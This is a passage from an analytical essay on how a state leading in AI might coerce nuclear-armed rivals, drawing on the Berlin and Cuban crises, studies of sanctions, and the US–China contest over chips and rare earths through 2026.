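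Khrushchev tried again in June 1961, having told the columnist Walter Lippmann in April that no Western statesman was stupid enough to start a war over Berlin in which hundreds of millions would die. On 25 July President Kennedy promised on television to defend West Berlin and announced a military build-up. On 3 August Khrushchev told his allies that war was possible and that the Americans could "unleash it".

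Ten days later, East German troops began sealing off West Berlin with what became the Berlin Wall. The Wall stopped the flight to the West that had been draining East Germany of workers. It stood on East German ground, so Western soldiers would have had to invade to remove it, and Kennedy had promised to defend only West Berlin. He sent about 1,500 more soldiers to the city, enough to strengthen the tripwire but not to hold off an attack. Raising the risk of war had saved West Berlin, but it had not stopped Khrushchev from closing the border, which the American threat did not cover.

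*Threading the Needle* attributes the failure of Khrushchev's ultimatums to American nuclear superiority. In 1961 the Soviet Union had only four operational launch sites for intercontinental missiles, so an American threat to escalate was believable. If this is right, a weaker state with a modest arsenal could not expect to do as well against an AI leader as the United States did against Khrushchev.

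The timing suggests that nuclear superiority alone was not enough to protect Berlin. The nuclear balance was much the same in April and August 1961, but Khrushchev changed his mind about what Kennedy was willing to do. In 1971, when Soviet missiles could devastate the United States whatever it did, the Soviet Union signed an agreement confirming Western access to Berlin instead of issuing another ultimatum. It had other reasons to want better relations by then, so this is only moderate evidence that American resolve, rather than superiority, protected the city.

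The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 is a closer match for a weaker state's position, because the Soviet Union was behind in nuclear forces and in conventional forces near Cuba. Kennedy feared that if he attacked the Soviet missile sites there, Moscow would seize Berlin and leave him no choice but to use nuclear weapons. If all else failed, he was prepared to publicly trade American missiles in Turkey for the Soviet ones. Kennedy's fear helped the Soviet Union even though Khrushchev had no intention of moving against Berlin. When a Soviet official suggested pressure there, Khrushchev told him to keep such advice to himself. Khrushchev still had to remove his missiles, but he got a promise that the United States would not invade Cuba and a private assurance that its missiles would leave Turkey.

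### Where raising the risk fails

A weaker state gains little by raising the risk of war over something it hardly values. If losing a distant fishing ground would be 0.5% as bad for it as nuclear war, it should accept at most a 0.5% risk of war to keep it. An AI leader that wants the fishing ground just as much will accept about the same risk. The leader then has the advantage, because it can win any fight that stays small. A careful leader would therefore look for gains its rival cares little about.

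Repeating the threat also adds to the total risk. A state that raises the risk of war to 3% in each of ten separate disputes runs a total risk of about 26%, more than almost any one of those disputes could justify. The leader runs the same risk, so it has a reason to make fewer demands, but it can choose when each dispute happens. Every crisis that ends safely may convince the leader that the danger was exaggerated.

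The worst case is a dispute in which each side believes it cares more about the outcome. Suppose both would accept a 25% risk of war, but each thinks the other will give up at 5%. Each expects to win by raising the risk slightly above 5%. When the other doesn't give up, each may conclude that one more step will be enough. Taiwan could produce such a dispute if an American president believed that losing the island would destroy America's alliances in Asia. A cap on a rival's AI programme could also produce one.

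In October 1961, two months after the Berlin Wall went up, East German border guards demanded to see the papers of an American diplomat on his way to the opera in East Berlin. The United States saw this as a challenge to its rights in the city and began sending armed escorts with its officials, which the Soviet Union saw as a challenge to the new border. American and Soviet tanks faced each other across Checkpoint Charlie for about 16 hours, until Kennedy and Khrushchev exchanged private messages and the tanks backed away a few metres at a time.

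## Financial sanctions and control of economic chokepoints

Raising the risk of war also endangers the stronger side, so an AI leader would prefer instruments that keep that risk low, and economic pressure is the obvious candidate. A state can refuse to sell, buy, lend or process payments without sending troops across a border, and Pakistan is the only nuclear state whose declared thresholds for using nuclear weapons include economic ruin.

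The economist Albert Hirschman explained how trade becomes leverage in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), a study of Nazi Germany's dealings with its smaller neighbours. Trade benefits both sides but rarely equally, and the side that would lose less by stopping can threaten to stop. Its leverage depends on what it would cost the other side to replace the trade. In 1938 Germany took more than half of Bulgaria's exports, while Bulgaria accounted for 1% or 2% of Germany's trade. Ending the trade would have done Germany little harm, but Bulgaria would have needed new buyers for most of its exports.

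A large economy therefore doesn't guarantee much leverage. *When global trade is about more than money* (Harvard Gazette, 2025) reports that the economists David Yang and Ernest Liu tested Hirschman's predictions and found that China has outsized influence over its trading partners, while the United States has less than the size of its economy would suggest.

Hirschman studied pairs of countries, but money and information also travel through networks that many countries share. Banks, for example, send payment instructions through SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative. Such networks tend to grow around a few hubs, because users prefer to join the hub that most others already use. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized Interdependence*, describe two ways a government with legal authority over a hub can exploit it. It can cut an adversary off, which they call the chokepoint effect. It can also watch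 the traffic, which they call the panopticon effect, after a prison design in which one guard can see every inmate.

The United States needed European cooperation both to monitor payments through SWIFT and to cut countries off from it. On the internet, it could demand data from American companies without asking its allies, but Farrell and Newman found that it had no domestic legal means to make those companies cut other countries off. An AI leader might gain more from monitoring transactions than from blocking them. Its systems could find the front companies that sanctioned states use by comparing more payment records, shipping logs and customs forms than any finance ministry could hire people to check, though those states could use AI to set up new ones.

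### How much a dominant supplier can demand

*A Framework for Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) formally models this kind of power. The target complies if complying would hurt it less than losing access. The dominant state can demand more by combining threats across several relationships. A foreign bank might risk losing its American clients to keep financing Iran's trade, but not its clients, its dollar payments and its software all at once. Secondary sanctions work this way, penalising firms in third countries for dealings that are legal where those firms operate.

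The same comparison limits what sanctions can get from a nuclear state. Suppose a rival counts nuclear disaster as a loss of 100 and giving up a province as a loss of 30. Sanctions that impose a loss of 5 can obtain concessions that the rival values at up to 5. To get the province, the leader would have to threaten a loss of more than 30, and the rival should accept up to a 30% risk of nuclear disaster to prevent that. Sanctions harsh enough to win a vital concession would therefore give the rival as much reason to risk nuclear disaster as an attack on the province would.

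Leverage rises steeply as the dominant state approaches complete control of a supply. In *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (2026), the same three economists calculate what happens when a state withholds its share *ω* of the foreign supply that a country buys. The price of foreign supply as a whole rises by a factor of

(1/(1 − *ω*))^(1/(*σ* − 1))

where *σ* measures how easily buyers can switch between foreign suppliers. They set *σ* at 1.78 for financial services, which are hard to replace, and at 6 for everything else. Those values give the following price increases.

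| Share of foreign supply withheld | Financial services | Goods and other services |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.4 times | 1.1 times |
| 85% | 11 times | 1.5 times |
| 90% | 19 times | 1.6 times |
| 95% | 47 times | 1.8 times |
| 99% | 366 times | 2.5 times |

The damage to the whole economy would be far smaller, because a country can turn to domestic suppliers and spends only a small share of its income on finance. But as the table shows, the United States and its allies often control more than 80% or 90% of the financial services that other countries import, which helps explain why Washington relies so heavily on financial sanctions. China's leverage comes almost entirely from manufacturing.

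Large countries are harder to pressure economically because they produce more at home. Among the 14 countries that Clayton and colleagues chart, Russia and China were the least exposed to pressure from the United States acting alone in 2019. With America's allies included, Russia was more exposed than India and Brazil, but China was still the least exposed.

Withholding an input also hurts much more than overcharging for it. Akimitsu (2026) points out in *Artificial Intelligence* that many critical inputs make up a tiny share of a product's cost. If a mineral accounts for 1% of a chip's cost, doubling the mineral's price raises the chip's cost by 1%, but a factory without the mineral can't make the chip.

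A dominant state can pressure foreign firms or foreign governments. *The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) uses the example of Huawei, the Chinese telecoms equipment maker that Washington wanted Europe to drop. Each firm that drops Huawei considers only its own loss, not how its departure makes the equipment less useful to everyone else. Firms may therefore give way under less pressure than their government would. But the firms that Washington can hurt are not always the ones using Huawei, and a government can make one industry change its behaviour to protect another.

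Financial sanctions could be useful to an AI leader even if a nuclear-armed rival refuses every demand, because firms elsewhere may still comply. When the United States left the Iran nuclear agreement in 2018 and reimposed sanctions, France's finance minister objected that the country was not the "economic policeman of the planet". Britain, France and Germany set up a company to handle trade with Iran outside the dollar system. It completed only one transaction before they closed it, because European firms would not risk their American business.

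### How often sanctions succeed

The best-known study of how often sanctions succeed is *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott, Kimberly Ann Elliott and Barbara Oegg. The 2007 edition covers 204 cases from 1914 to 2000. It scores each case from 1 to 4 on how far the sender got what it wanted, and from 1 to 4 on how much the sanctions contributed. It counts a case as a success if the two scores multiply to 9 or more, and 34% of cases met that threshold. Sanctions worked about half the time when the sender wanted a modest change in policy, but only about a fifth of the time when it wanted to stop a military adventure.

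An earlier edition listed 40 successes in 115 cases, but the political scientist Robert Pape reviewed them and accepted only five. He counted a success only if the target conceded a significant part of the demand after sanctions were threatened or imposed, and no other cause explained the concession better. Of the other 35, he attributed 18 to military force. He found that the target had not conceded in eight, that six were ordinary trade disputes, and that three were impossible to judge. Elliott replied that her team had asked whether sanctions contributed to an outcome, and had never claimed that they worked alone.

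Elliott's standard makes sense for a state that can combine sanctions with force. But an AI leader cannot use large-scale force against a nuclear-armed rival, so it should expect results closer to Pape's.

Both counts probably understate what economic power achieves. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World*, note that the most powerful threats never turn into sanctions, because the target gives in first. The lists therefore overrepresent targets that had already decided to resist. *Indirect Geoeconomic Influence* (2026) also notes that full compliance is an unrealistic standard, in discussing the political scientist David Baldwin, who compared sanctions with what would have happened without them.

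Theory and past cases suggest that sanctions work best when a few cooperating countries control the supply, replacing it is slow and expensive, and the concession demanded is small compared with the damage. The target also has to believe that the pressure will end if it complies. Washington made that harder for future targets to believe when it left the Iran nuclear agreement while inspectors were still reporting that Iran had kept to it.

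### Russia since 2022

Governments often impose sanctions for several reasons at once. They may want to change the target's policy, weaken its ability to carry that policy out, or signal to the target and others how seriously they take it. Sanctions can weaken a country's army for years without changing its government's policy.

Western governments threatened severe sanctions to deter Russia from invading Ukraine in February 2022, but Russia invaded anyway. Within days they froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves, roughly half the total, and had several large Russian banks disconnected from SWIFT. Russia had anticipated some of this and cut the dollar's share of its reserves to about a tenth by early 2022, but it still held about a third in euros, and Europe joined the freeze.

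The International Monetary Fund predicted in April 2022 that Russia's economy would shrink by 8.5% that year. It shrank by a little over 1%, then grew by more than 4% in both 2023 and 2024. Growth fell to about 1% in 2025, and in January 2026 the Fund expected less than 1% for 2026. Much of the growth came from weapons production, which adds to GDP without making most Russians better off. The central bank raised interest rates to 21% in late 2024 to contain inflation.

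Clayton and colleagues attribute part of Russia's resilience to its preparations after it annexed Crimea in 2014, when it expanded its own payment system and connected to Chinese ones. Russia also benefited from record export revenues in 2022, because the war pushed up oil and gas prices and Europe was still buying.

Western governments wanted to reduce Moscow's oil income without stopping its exports, since Russia produced about a tenth of the world's supply. From December 2022 a price cap allowed Western companies to ship and insure Russian crude only if it sold for $60 a barrel or less. Russia responded by assembling a "shadow fleet" of ageing tankers insured outside the countries enforcing the cap. Tankers and insurance turned out to be much easier to replace than dollar payments. Britain and the EU lowered their cap to $47.60 in September 2025, but the United States did not. The Russian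 government's oil and gas revenue fell by about a quarter that year, partly because world oil prices had fallen.

Sanctions have weakened Russia's military capacity somewhat, though nobody can say precisely how many fewer missiles it has built. They have not changed its policy. In June 2024 Putin demanded that Ukraine withdraw from all four provinces Russia had annexed and give up joining NATO. In early 2026 Russia was still demanding the parts of the Donbas it had failed to take.

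The coalition also gave Putin little reason to think that a partial concession would bring relief. The G7 has said the reserves will stay frozen until Russia pays for the damage it caused, and the EU made its freeze indefinite in December 2025. There are good reasons to make Russia pay, but a penalty that lasts whatever the target does is a poor means of coercion. The freeze may still influence other governments. China, for instance, now knows that its reserves in Western currencies would be at risk in a war over Taiwan.

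### North Korea

North Korea has a far smaller economy than Russia and has also held out against sanctions. The UN Security Council has imposed sanctions on the country since its first nuclear test in 2006, and in 2016 and 2017 it tightened them sharply, banning exports of coal, textiles and seafood and capping fuel imports. North Korea's exports fell by about 90% between 2016 and 2018, and South Korea's central bank estimated that the economy shrank by 3.5% in 2017 and 4.1% in 2018. During those years North Korea tested its most powerful bomb and its first intercontinental missiles.

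The sanctions did get Kim Jong Un to negotiate. At a summit in Hanoi in February 2019, he offered to dismantle facilities at Yongbyon, his main nuclear site, in exchange for relief from most of the economic sanctions. President Trump wanted more and left without a deal. Kim was apparently willing to trade some of his capacity to make more bombs, but he did not offer to give up the bombs he already had.

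An earlier and much smaller measure achieved more for a time. In 2005 the US Treasury accused Banco Delta Asia, a bank in Macau, of laundering money for Pyongyang. The Macau authorities froze about $25 million of North Korean money, and banks elsewhere stopped dealing with the country for fear of losing access to the dollar. North Korea boycotted nuclear talks and tested a bomb in 2006. The following year Washington arranged for the return of the money, and North Korea then met a limited and reversible demand by shutting down its reactor at Yongbyon. It restarted its weapons work in 2009.

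China controls the most important chokepoint, since it accounts for more than 90% of North Korea's trade, and it does not want its neighbour to collapse. Russia became a second outlet when it began buying North Korean shells for its war in Ukraine. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored the sanctions. South Korea's central bank estimated that North Korea's economy grew by 3.7% that year. North Korea also raises money through theft. The FBI blamed it for stealing about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025, roughly a twentieth of North Korea's annual output.

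To coerce North Korea more effectively, an AI leader would need China's cooperation more than it would need a larger economy. If its main rival were China, no outside state would have as much control over China's trade as China has over North Korea's.

### Why coercion drives others to leave

Each use of a chokepoint gives other countries a reason to build a way around it. In the model of Clayton and colleagues, governments expect the dominant state to exploit their dependence, so they subsidise domestic alternatives and restrict the use of foreign ones. Each country that leaves the shared network makes it less useful to those that stay. In the simplest version of the model, all leave completely, although all would have been better off in a common system without coercion.

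Alternative financial services can weaken a dominant state's leverage even if they aren't good. In the table above, a state that controls 99% of foreign financial services can raise their price by a factor of 366 by withdrawing. If a competitor's share grows from 1% to 10%, that factor falls to 19, so the dominant state loses most of its leverage while it still controls 90% of the market. Further growth to 50% has a smaller effect, lowering the factor from 19 to 2.4.

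Russia and China say they now settle more than 90% of their trade in roubles and yuan. Central banks bought more than 1,000 tonnes of gold in each of the three years after the freeze of Russia's reserves, about twice their average over the previous decade, according to the World Gold Council. India is building its own payment and settlement systems, and euro-area governments want a digital euro partly to depend less on American payment systems. Chinese companies also raised their spending on research after the United States restricted chip sales to them.

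Pressure on allies can have the same effect. In June 2026 Washington ordered an American AI company to obtain licences before giving any foreigner access to its two most advanced models. The company could not quickly tell foreign users from domestic ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) recommends that dependent countries negotiate guaranteed access and keep openly available models in reserve.

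But countries are slow to reduce their dependence on these chokepoints. The dollar's share of the world's disclosed currency reserves fell only from about 59% at the end of 2021 to about 57% in 2025, and Russia needed eight years after annexing Crimea to build partial defences against sanctions. An AI leader whose advantage grew quickly might have several years to use its chokepoints before others could replace them. The more it demanded in those years, the more other governments would spend to replace them sooner.

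Clayton and colleagues conclude that a dominant state can gain by credibly limiting its own coercion, for example by accepting the rules of an international organisation. It gives up some demands but keeps countries in the network that makes its threats effective. Such limits would probably not reassure a nuclear-armed rival, which has good reason to prepare for the worst. But they could keep third countries from joining the rival's alternative network, and the leader would need those countries' cooperation to coerce the rival.

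## The US–China contest over chips, tariffs and rare earths

The United States and China have more trade to withhold from each other than any other two nuclear-armed states have ever had. US law applies to most of the companies that design and make the chips used to train AI models. Chinese companies refine most of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets for cars, drones and missiles. Since 2022 each government has restricted things the other needs, and each has traded away some of its restrictions. Because the United States also leads in AI, the contest shows what an AI leader can get through economic pressure on a nuclear-armed rival that controls supplies the leader needs.

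### What the American controls restrict

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, issued its first broad rules on advanced chips on 7 October 2022. It wanted to limit China's ability to buy or make chips critical for military advantage. The rules required companies to get a licence to send China the most powerful AI chips, and BIS would usually refuse applications.

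The 2022 rules covered a chip only if it exceeded two limits. The first was a processing performance score of 4,800, which BIS calculates by multiplying the trillions of operations a chip performs each second by the number of bits in each operation. The A100, then a leading chip from the American designer Nvidia, scored about 5,000. The second limit was on how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips, which matters because developers train large models on thousands of chips at once.

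Nvidia slowed the connections between chips, left their computing power almost unchanged, and sold the results in China as the A800 and H800. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese customers bought about 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s before BIS changed its rules in October 2023. The new rules dropped the test of connection speed and added a limit on performance density, a chip's performance score divided by its area. Nvidia then designed the H20 to fall just below the new limits. It had about 15% of the H200's computing power but enough memory bandwidth to run trained models well. Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million H20s before Washington restricted them in April 2025.

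BIS also restricted the means of making chips. American equipment needs a licence to go to a Chinese factory that makes advanced processors or memory, and American citizens and residents need one to help such a factory. In December 2024 BIS extended its controls to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside an AI processor and feed it data.

Several of the most important companies in the chip supply chain are not American. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures Nvidia's chips, and South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung make most high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The Dutch government has never let ASML sell extreme ultraviolet machines to China, and in 2023 the Netherlands and Japan also restricted some less advanced chipmaking equipment. Washington can also claim authority over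 foreign products made with American technology, a clear case of what Farrell and Newman call weaponized interdependence.

### From the mineral ban to the Busan truce

BIS announced the HBM controls on 2 December 2024. The next day China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which go into chips, satellites and weapons. Beijing attached no specific demand to the ban, and BIS kept its rules.

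The contest grew much larger in April 2025, when President Trump announced new tariffs on most of the world. He wanted smaller trade deficits and, from China, action against the chemicals used to make fentanyl. China retaliated, and by 11 April the new American tariffs on Chinese goods had reached 145% and China's new tariffs on American goods 125%. China had also begun requiring export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets that contain them.

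Chinese magnet exports in May 2025 were about three-quarters lower than a year before, and Ford closed a Chicago car factory for a week because it ran short of magnets. The two governments met in Geneva that month and cut their tariffs by 115 percentage points for 90 days. Washington then complained that China was still slow to issue licences, and it stopped American sales of chip-design software and jet-engine parts to China. The two sides agreed in London in June to reverse these measures.

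In July Washington let Nvidia resume H20 sales to China, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the decision was part of the agreement on magnets. American officials had earlier insisted that the chip controls were not negotiable. China made little use of this concession because its officials wanted companies to use Chinese chips and discouraged them from buying the H20.

In late September Washington extended its export blacklist to any company at least half owned by a blacklisted one. On 9 October China announced export licensing for five more rare earths and claimed authority over some foreign-made products in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of the value. The second measure closely resembled the American claim over foreign products made with American technology. Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff from November.

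Trump and Chinese leader Xi Jinping met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October and agreed to a one-year truce. Hindustan Times' *China to suspend some rare earth curbs, US chip firm probes* (2025) sets out the terms as the White House described them. China would suspend the October controls, issue general licences for rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite, and end its investigations of American chip companies. It would also buy 12 million tonnes of American soybeans that season and at least 25 million a year for three years. The United States would drop the threatened 100% tariff, keep other tariffs on hold, roll back its expanded blacklist and cut its fentanyl-related tariff from 20% to 10%.

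Most of these terms reversed steps the two governments had taken that year. The United States regained access to minerals it could buy freely a few years earlier, and China regained lower tariffs on its exports. *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, says China's mineral controls helped make Washington back down.

### The truce in 2026

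Washington loosened its chip controls further after Busan. In December 2025 Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200, a far more powerful chip than the H20, to approved Chinese customers if the US government received a quarter of the revenue, and BIS changed its licensing in January. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) observed that Congress was considering tighter limits on rented chips at the same time, leaving US aims unclear. China effectively blocked H200 imports, again to help its own chipmakers.

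The Supreme Court weakened the American position in February 2026 by striking down the tariffs Trump had imposed under emergency powers. The truce survived, but American officials complained that China was delivering less than it had promised. According to The National, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent urged China in early November to "fully and immediately" honour its Busan commitments, and on 9 November the two sides extended the truce to 10 January 2027.

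A week later BIS moved against rented computing power. Chinese companies could not legally import Nvidia's best chips, but they could use them over the internet in data centres abroad. This access was hard to regulate, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). A bill to control it had passed the House of Representatives, but industry groups and foreign governments resisted the bill, and lawyers disagreed about when a cloud service counts as an export.

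BIS got around that difficulty by controlling the chips instead of the service. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), a supplier anywhere in the world now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that gives companies from China or other countries under an American arms embargo more than 12 million points of processing performance. An Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, scores about 16,000, so the limit equals about 750 of them. Developers use tens of thousands of chips to train the most advanced models.

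The rule can also apply to chips already installed abroad if their owner starts renting them to Chinese companies. Data centres that were already serving such companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. BIS also began requiring licences for advanced chips sent to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, where it saw a high risk of smuggling, but exempted companies based in the United States. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) adds that Washington may restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion, so the United States partly pressures China by pressuring third countries.

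Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reported that China's foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion". The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, but on 24 November China extended the suspension of its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony until 27 January. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund told VOA (2026) that China still required licences and still prohibited exports to American military users.

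The Straits Times offers several reasons for Beijing's restraint. Officials want to see how strictly Washington enforces the rule. Xi wants calm before a party congress in 2027. He may also trust Trump more than the rest of the administration, since Trump had just lobbied Nvidia to reinstate its chief executive, Jensen Huang, who opposes strict chip controls.

Days later, on 25 November, the US Trade Representative proposed tariffs on 14 economies whose governments, it said, cause factories to produce more than a market would support. Kelley Drye's *USTR Proposes Section 301 Overcapacity Tariffs On 14 Of 16 Economies Investigated* (2026) gives China's rate as 20% for most goods, possibly rising to 40%. The 20% includes a tariff over forced labour that has applied since July, so the increase would be about 10 percentage points at most, according to Steptoe's *USTR Releases Its Preliminary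 Determination In Its Section 301 Structural Excess Capacity* (2026). The proposal mainly rebuilds the tariffs that the Supreme Court struck down. It also covers Japan, South Korea and the European Union, whose help the United States needs on chips. *USTR’s Overcapacity Findings* (Gundermann, 2026) argues that the tariffs would set back American efforts against excess capacity.

On 30 November China announced that exporters of many robots, robot joints and related software would need licences from 29 December. 24tv.ua's *Китай вводит новые экспортные правила, которые повлияют на технологический сектор США*, a Ukrainian news report, suggests this may be a response to the data-centre rule. Also on 30 November, three American agencies warned companies about six Chinese decrees issued since April. The most important decree lets Chinese authorities punish companies and people who help carry out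 foreign measures that Beijing considers improper, including American sanctions and export controls. Some companies may therefore be unable to comply with both American and Chinese law.

### How much computing power China has

Analysts measure AI computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that could do the same amount of arithmetic. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, counted the chips available to Chinese users by source.

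| Source | Estimate in H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

A separate ChinaTalk estimate, based on how much computing power China's models would need, reached nearly the same total.

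Other estimates of China's share look lower, mainly because they count different things. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, found that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the computing power of the leading AI chips at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that about 10% of the AI computing power built since 2022 has ended up in China and 72% in the United States. ChinaTalk's figures give similar shares when divided by its world total of 20 million H100-equivalents. Legal imports and chips from Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, make up about 6%. Adding smuggled chips and other Chinese makers' chips raises the share to 9%, and including rented chips raises it to 14%.

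Before the controls, Nvidia earned 20% to 25% of its data-centre revenue in China. If Chinese companies had kept buying at that rate, they would probably have about twice their current share of the world's chips. This estimate is rough because American companies have spent so much on data centres since 2022 that China's share might have fallen even without the controls.

Estimates of chip smuggling rely on indirect evidence. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 alone. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) put the total through 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. It used two methods. One added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say went missing, almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and guessed that investigators detect about a quarter of what is smuggled. The other multiplied the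 number of black-market sellers in China by their likely sales. ChinaTalk's figure is lower partly because it assumed that smugglers carried fewer of Nvidia's newest and most powerful chips.

Trade records suggest substantial smuggling, at least through Malaysia. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

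Estimates of rented computing power vary too. In late May, King (2026) calculated in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* that renting even a modest share of American cloud capacity could be raising China's computing power by more than 60%. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, puts rented chips at nearly a quarter of China's supply and smuggled chips at a fifth, while ChinaTalk's figures imply 36% and 16%. On either estimate, about half of China's computing power came from chips that American rules were meant to keep out of China or did not yet cover, so the November 2026 rule could have a large effect if Washington enforces it.

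ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese developers can use most of the rented chips for large training runs, because the distance slows communication. But Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* reports that Chinese companies already run sophisticated training operations overseas, and predicts that the next year will be painful for them. The president of Tencent has said that its model training will slow. Tencent and other large Chinese technology firms have stockpiles of Nvidia chips, but smaller developers such as DeepSeek don't have other businesses to fund them through a delay.

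The effect on AI models has been much smaller so far. Chinese developers have stayed only about six months behind American ones with a fraction of the chips. They have found ways to train models with less computing power, and American companies accuse them of training on the outputs of American models. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, an article in the state newspaper Global Times, quotes a Chinese industry expert, Xiang Ligang, who accepts that the gap between the two countries' best models could persist for some time. A state newspaper would normally have a reason to play the gap down.

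### Do the controls speed up Chinese self-reliance?

Supporters of the controls argue that scale is an advantage in AI and that China cannot make enough good chips. David Feith, a former Trump administration official, cites an Institute for Progress estimate that Huawei will make only 1% to 2% as much AI computing power in 2026 as the United States. Epoch AI, which allows for more stockpiled and smuggled parts, estimates a little under 4% of Nvidia's output, or 880,000 H100-equivalents against 23 million. Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, and each has about a seventh of the rated computing power. Anthropic, an American AI company that competes with Chinese developers and so benefits from the controls, has called them "incredibly successful".

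Critics reply that the controls gave Chinese chipmakers customers they would not otherwise have had. Huawei's share of the Chinese market for AI processors doubled in two years to about a fifth in 2025, and the bank UBS expects Chinese suppliers to provide nearly 90% of the country's AI processors in 2028, up from 40% in 2025. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) notes that Chinese chip production sped up as the controls tightened, and that scarcity probably encouraged more efficient models. The newsletter AI Central argues that Washington's reversals taught Chinese planners that it could withdraw access at any time. By the time the United States offered the H200, Beijing had put $47.5 billion into its third national chip fund.

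These market shares are weak evidence of whether China is catching up. If foreign chips disappear from a market, domestic suppliers can reach 90% of it even if they sell too few chips to meet demand. China wanted self-reliance long before 2022. It set up its first national chip fund in 2014, and it turned away the H20 and H200 after Washington allowed them, so Chinese policy has also shifted demand to Huawei.

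The strongest evidence that the controls work comes from the restrictions on tools and memory. A ban on Nvidia chips raises demand for Huawei's, but Huawei can meet that demand only if its suppliers make enough parts. Its main shortage in 2026 is high-bandwidth memory (HBM). CXMT, the largest Chinese memory maker, has started producing an HBM generation that South Korean companies shipped in 2022, and only a fifth of that output is usable. Epoch AI estimates that with Chinese-made HBM alone, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times China's domestic supply of usable HBM in 2028, it would reach about 11%.

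An AI leader might therefore do better to sell some finished chips while still restricting tools and memory. The sales would take customers from the rival's chipmakers, and the restrictions would keep those chipmakers from expanding. But the rival would get more computing power in the meantime, and China's refusal of the H200 suggests it might not buy the chips.

The value of the slowdown depends largely on when AI becomes decisive. If the most important advances come before 2030, a rival with few chips in those years could miss them, and its chip industry's later growth would matter less. If AI spreads slowly over decades, the controls may have cost American companies a large market in exchange for a temporary lead. Chan, who studies Chinese industrial policy, told a congressional committee that Beijing is concentrating on efficient models and using AI widely across its economy, so it may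 also need less computing power than American developers do.

### Why China could match American leverage

Both sides would need years to replace what the other controls, but the harm from losing magnets comes much sooner.

| What is withheld | Supplier's position | When a shortage hurts | How long replacement takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips (US) | Huawei makes under 4% of Nvidia's output | Gradually, since existing chips keep working | Three- to four-year lag until at least 2030 |
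| Advanced lithography machines (Netherlands) | ASML is the only maker | Gradually, as chips elsewhere improve | Probably after 2030 |
| Refined rare earths and magnets (China) | 91% of refining, more for magnets | Within weeks, once factories use up their stocks | Several years |
| Gallium (China) | 99% of primary production | Within months, depending on stocks | Several years |
| Robot joints (China) | Far cheaper than rivals | At once for small manufacturers | Available elsewhere at over twice the price |

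The rare-earth figure is the International Energy Agency's for 2024, as The National reports it, and the estimates for chips and lithography come from Epoch AI. The timing of the shortages and the replacement times for minerals are judgements from past cases, the best of which is Japan. After China cut its rare-earth shipments during a territorial dispute in 2010, Japan invested in an Australian mining company, found substitutes and built up stocks. China's share of Japan's rare-earth imports fell from about 90% to about 60% over about a decade. In July 2025 the Pentagon bought a stake in MP Materials, the main American rare-earth miner, to help pay for a large magnet factory that the company planned to open in 2028.

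A government that loses access to new chips can keep using the ones it has, so the main harm is slower growth, but a car factory that runs out of magnets has to stop production. American leaders therefore faced closed factories within weeks of China's April 2025 controls, while China's leaders faced a loss that would build up over several years.

Washington also had trouble using chips as a bargaining tool because it saw keeping them from China as a goal in itself. Beijing has no reason to concede anything for the best US chips if the United States means to withhold them whatever China does. Offering the H20 and H200 showed that Washington could bargain over chips, but it also weakened its claim that China's access to them was dangerous in itself.

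An AI leader with a larger advantage than the United States has now would face the same problem as long as it depended on a rival for a few critical inputs. It would do best to build up stocks and alternative suppliers before applying pressure. AI could speed up the search for substitute materials or the design of new refineries, but the leader would still need to build the refineries and train people to run them. Meanwhile, the rival could restrict those inputs first, while the leader still depended on them.

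### What the pressure achieved

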